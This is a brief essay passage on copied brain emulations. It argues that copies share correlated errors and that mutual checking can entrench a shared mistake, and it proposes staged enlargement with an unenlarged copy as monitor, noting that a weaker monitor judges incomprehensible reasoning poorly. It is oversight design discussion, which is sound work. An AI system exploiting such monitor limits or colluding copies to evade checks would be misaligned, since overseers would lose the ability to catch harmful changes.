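Copies of an emulation share their mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, divides the variance of a group's average error into a part that shrinks as agents join and a part that does not. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten agents leaves 37% of a single agent's variance, and averaging a thousand leaves 30%. The danger for emulations is greatest when the copies check one another. An argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest, and their agreement will make it look sound. Adding emulations of other people to the group would help.

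A hidden flaw in an emulation with a million copies harms all of them. Operators could limit the harm from a failed enlargement to one person by enlarging a single emulation and waiting a long time before copying it. The unenlarged copy they keep for comparison could also monitor the enlarged one. It would know better than anyone what that person used to care about and might notice if this had changed, but it would be a poor judge of reasoning it couldn't follow.
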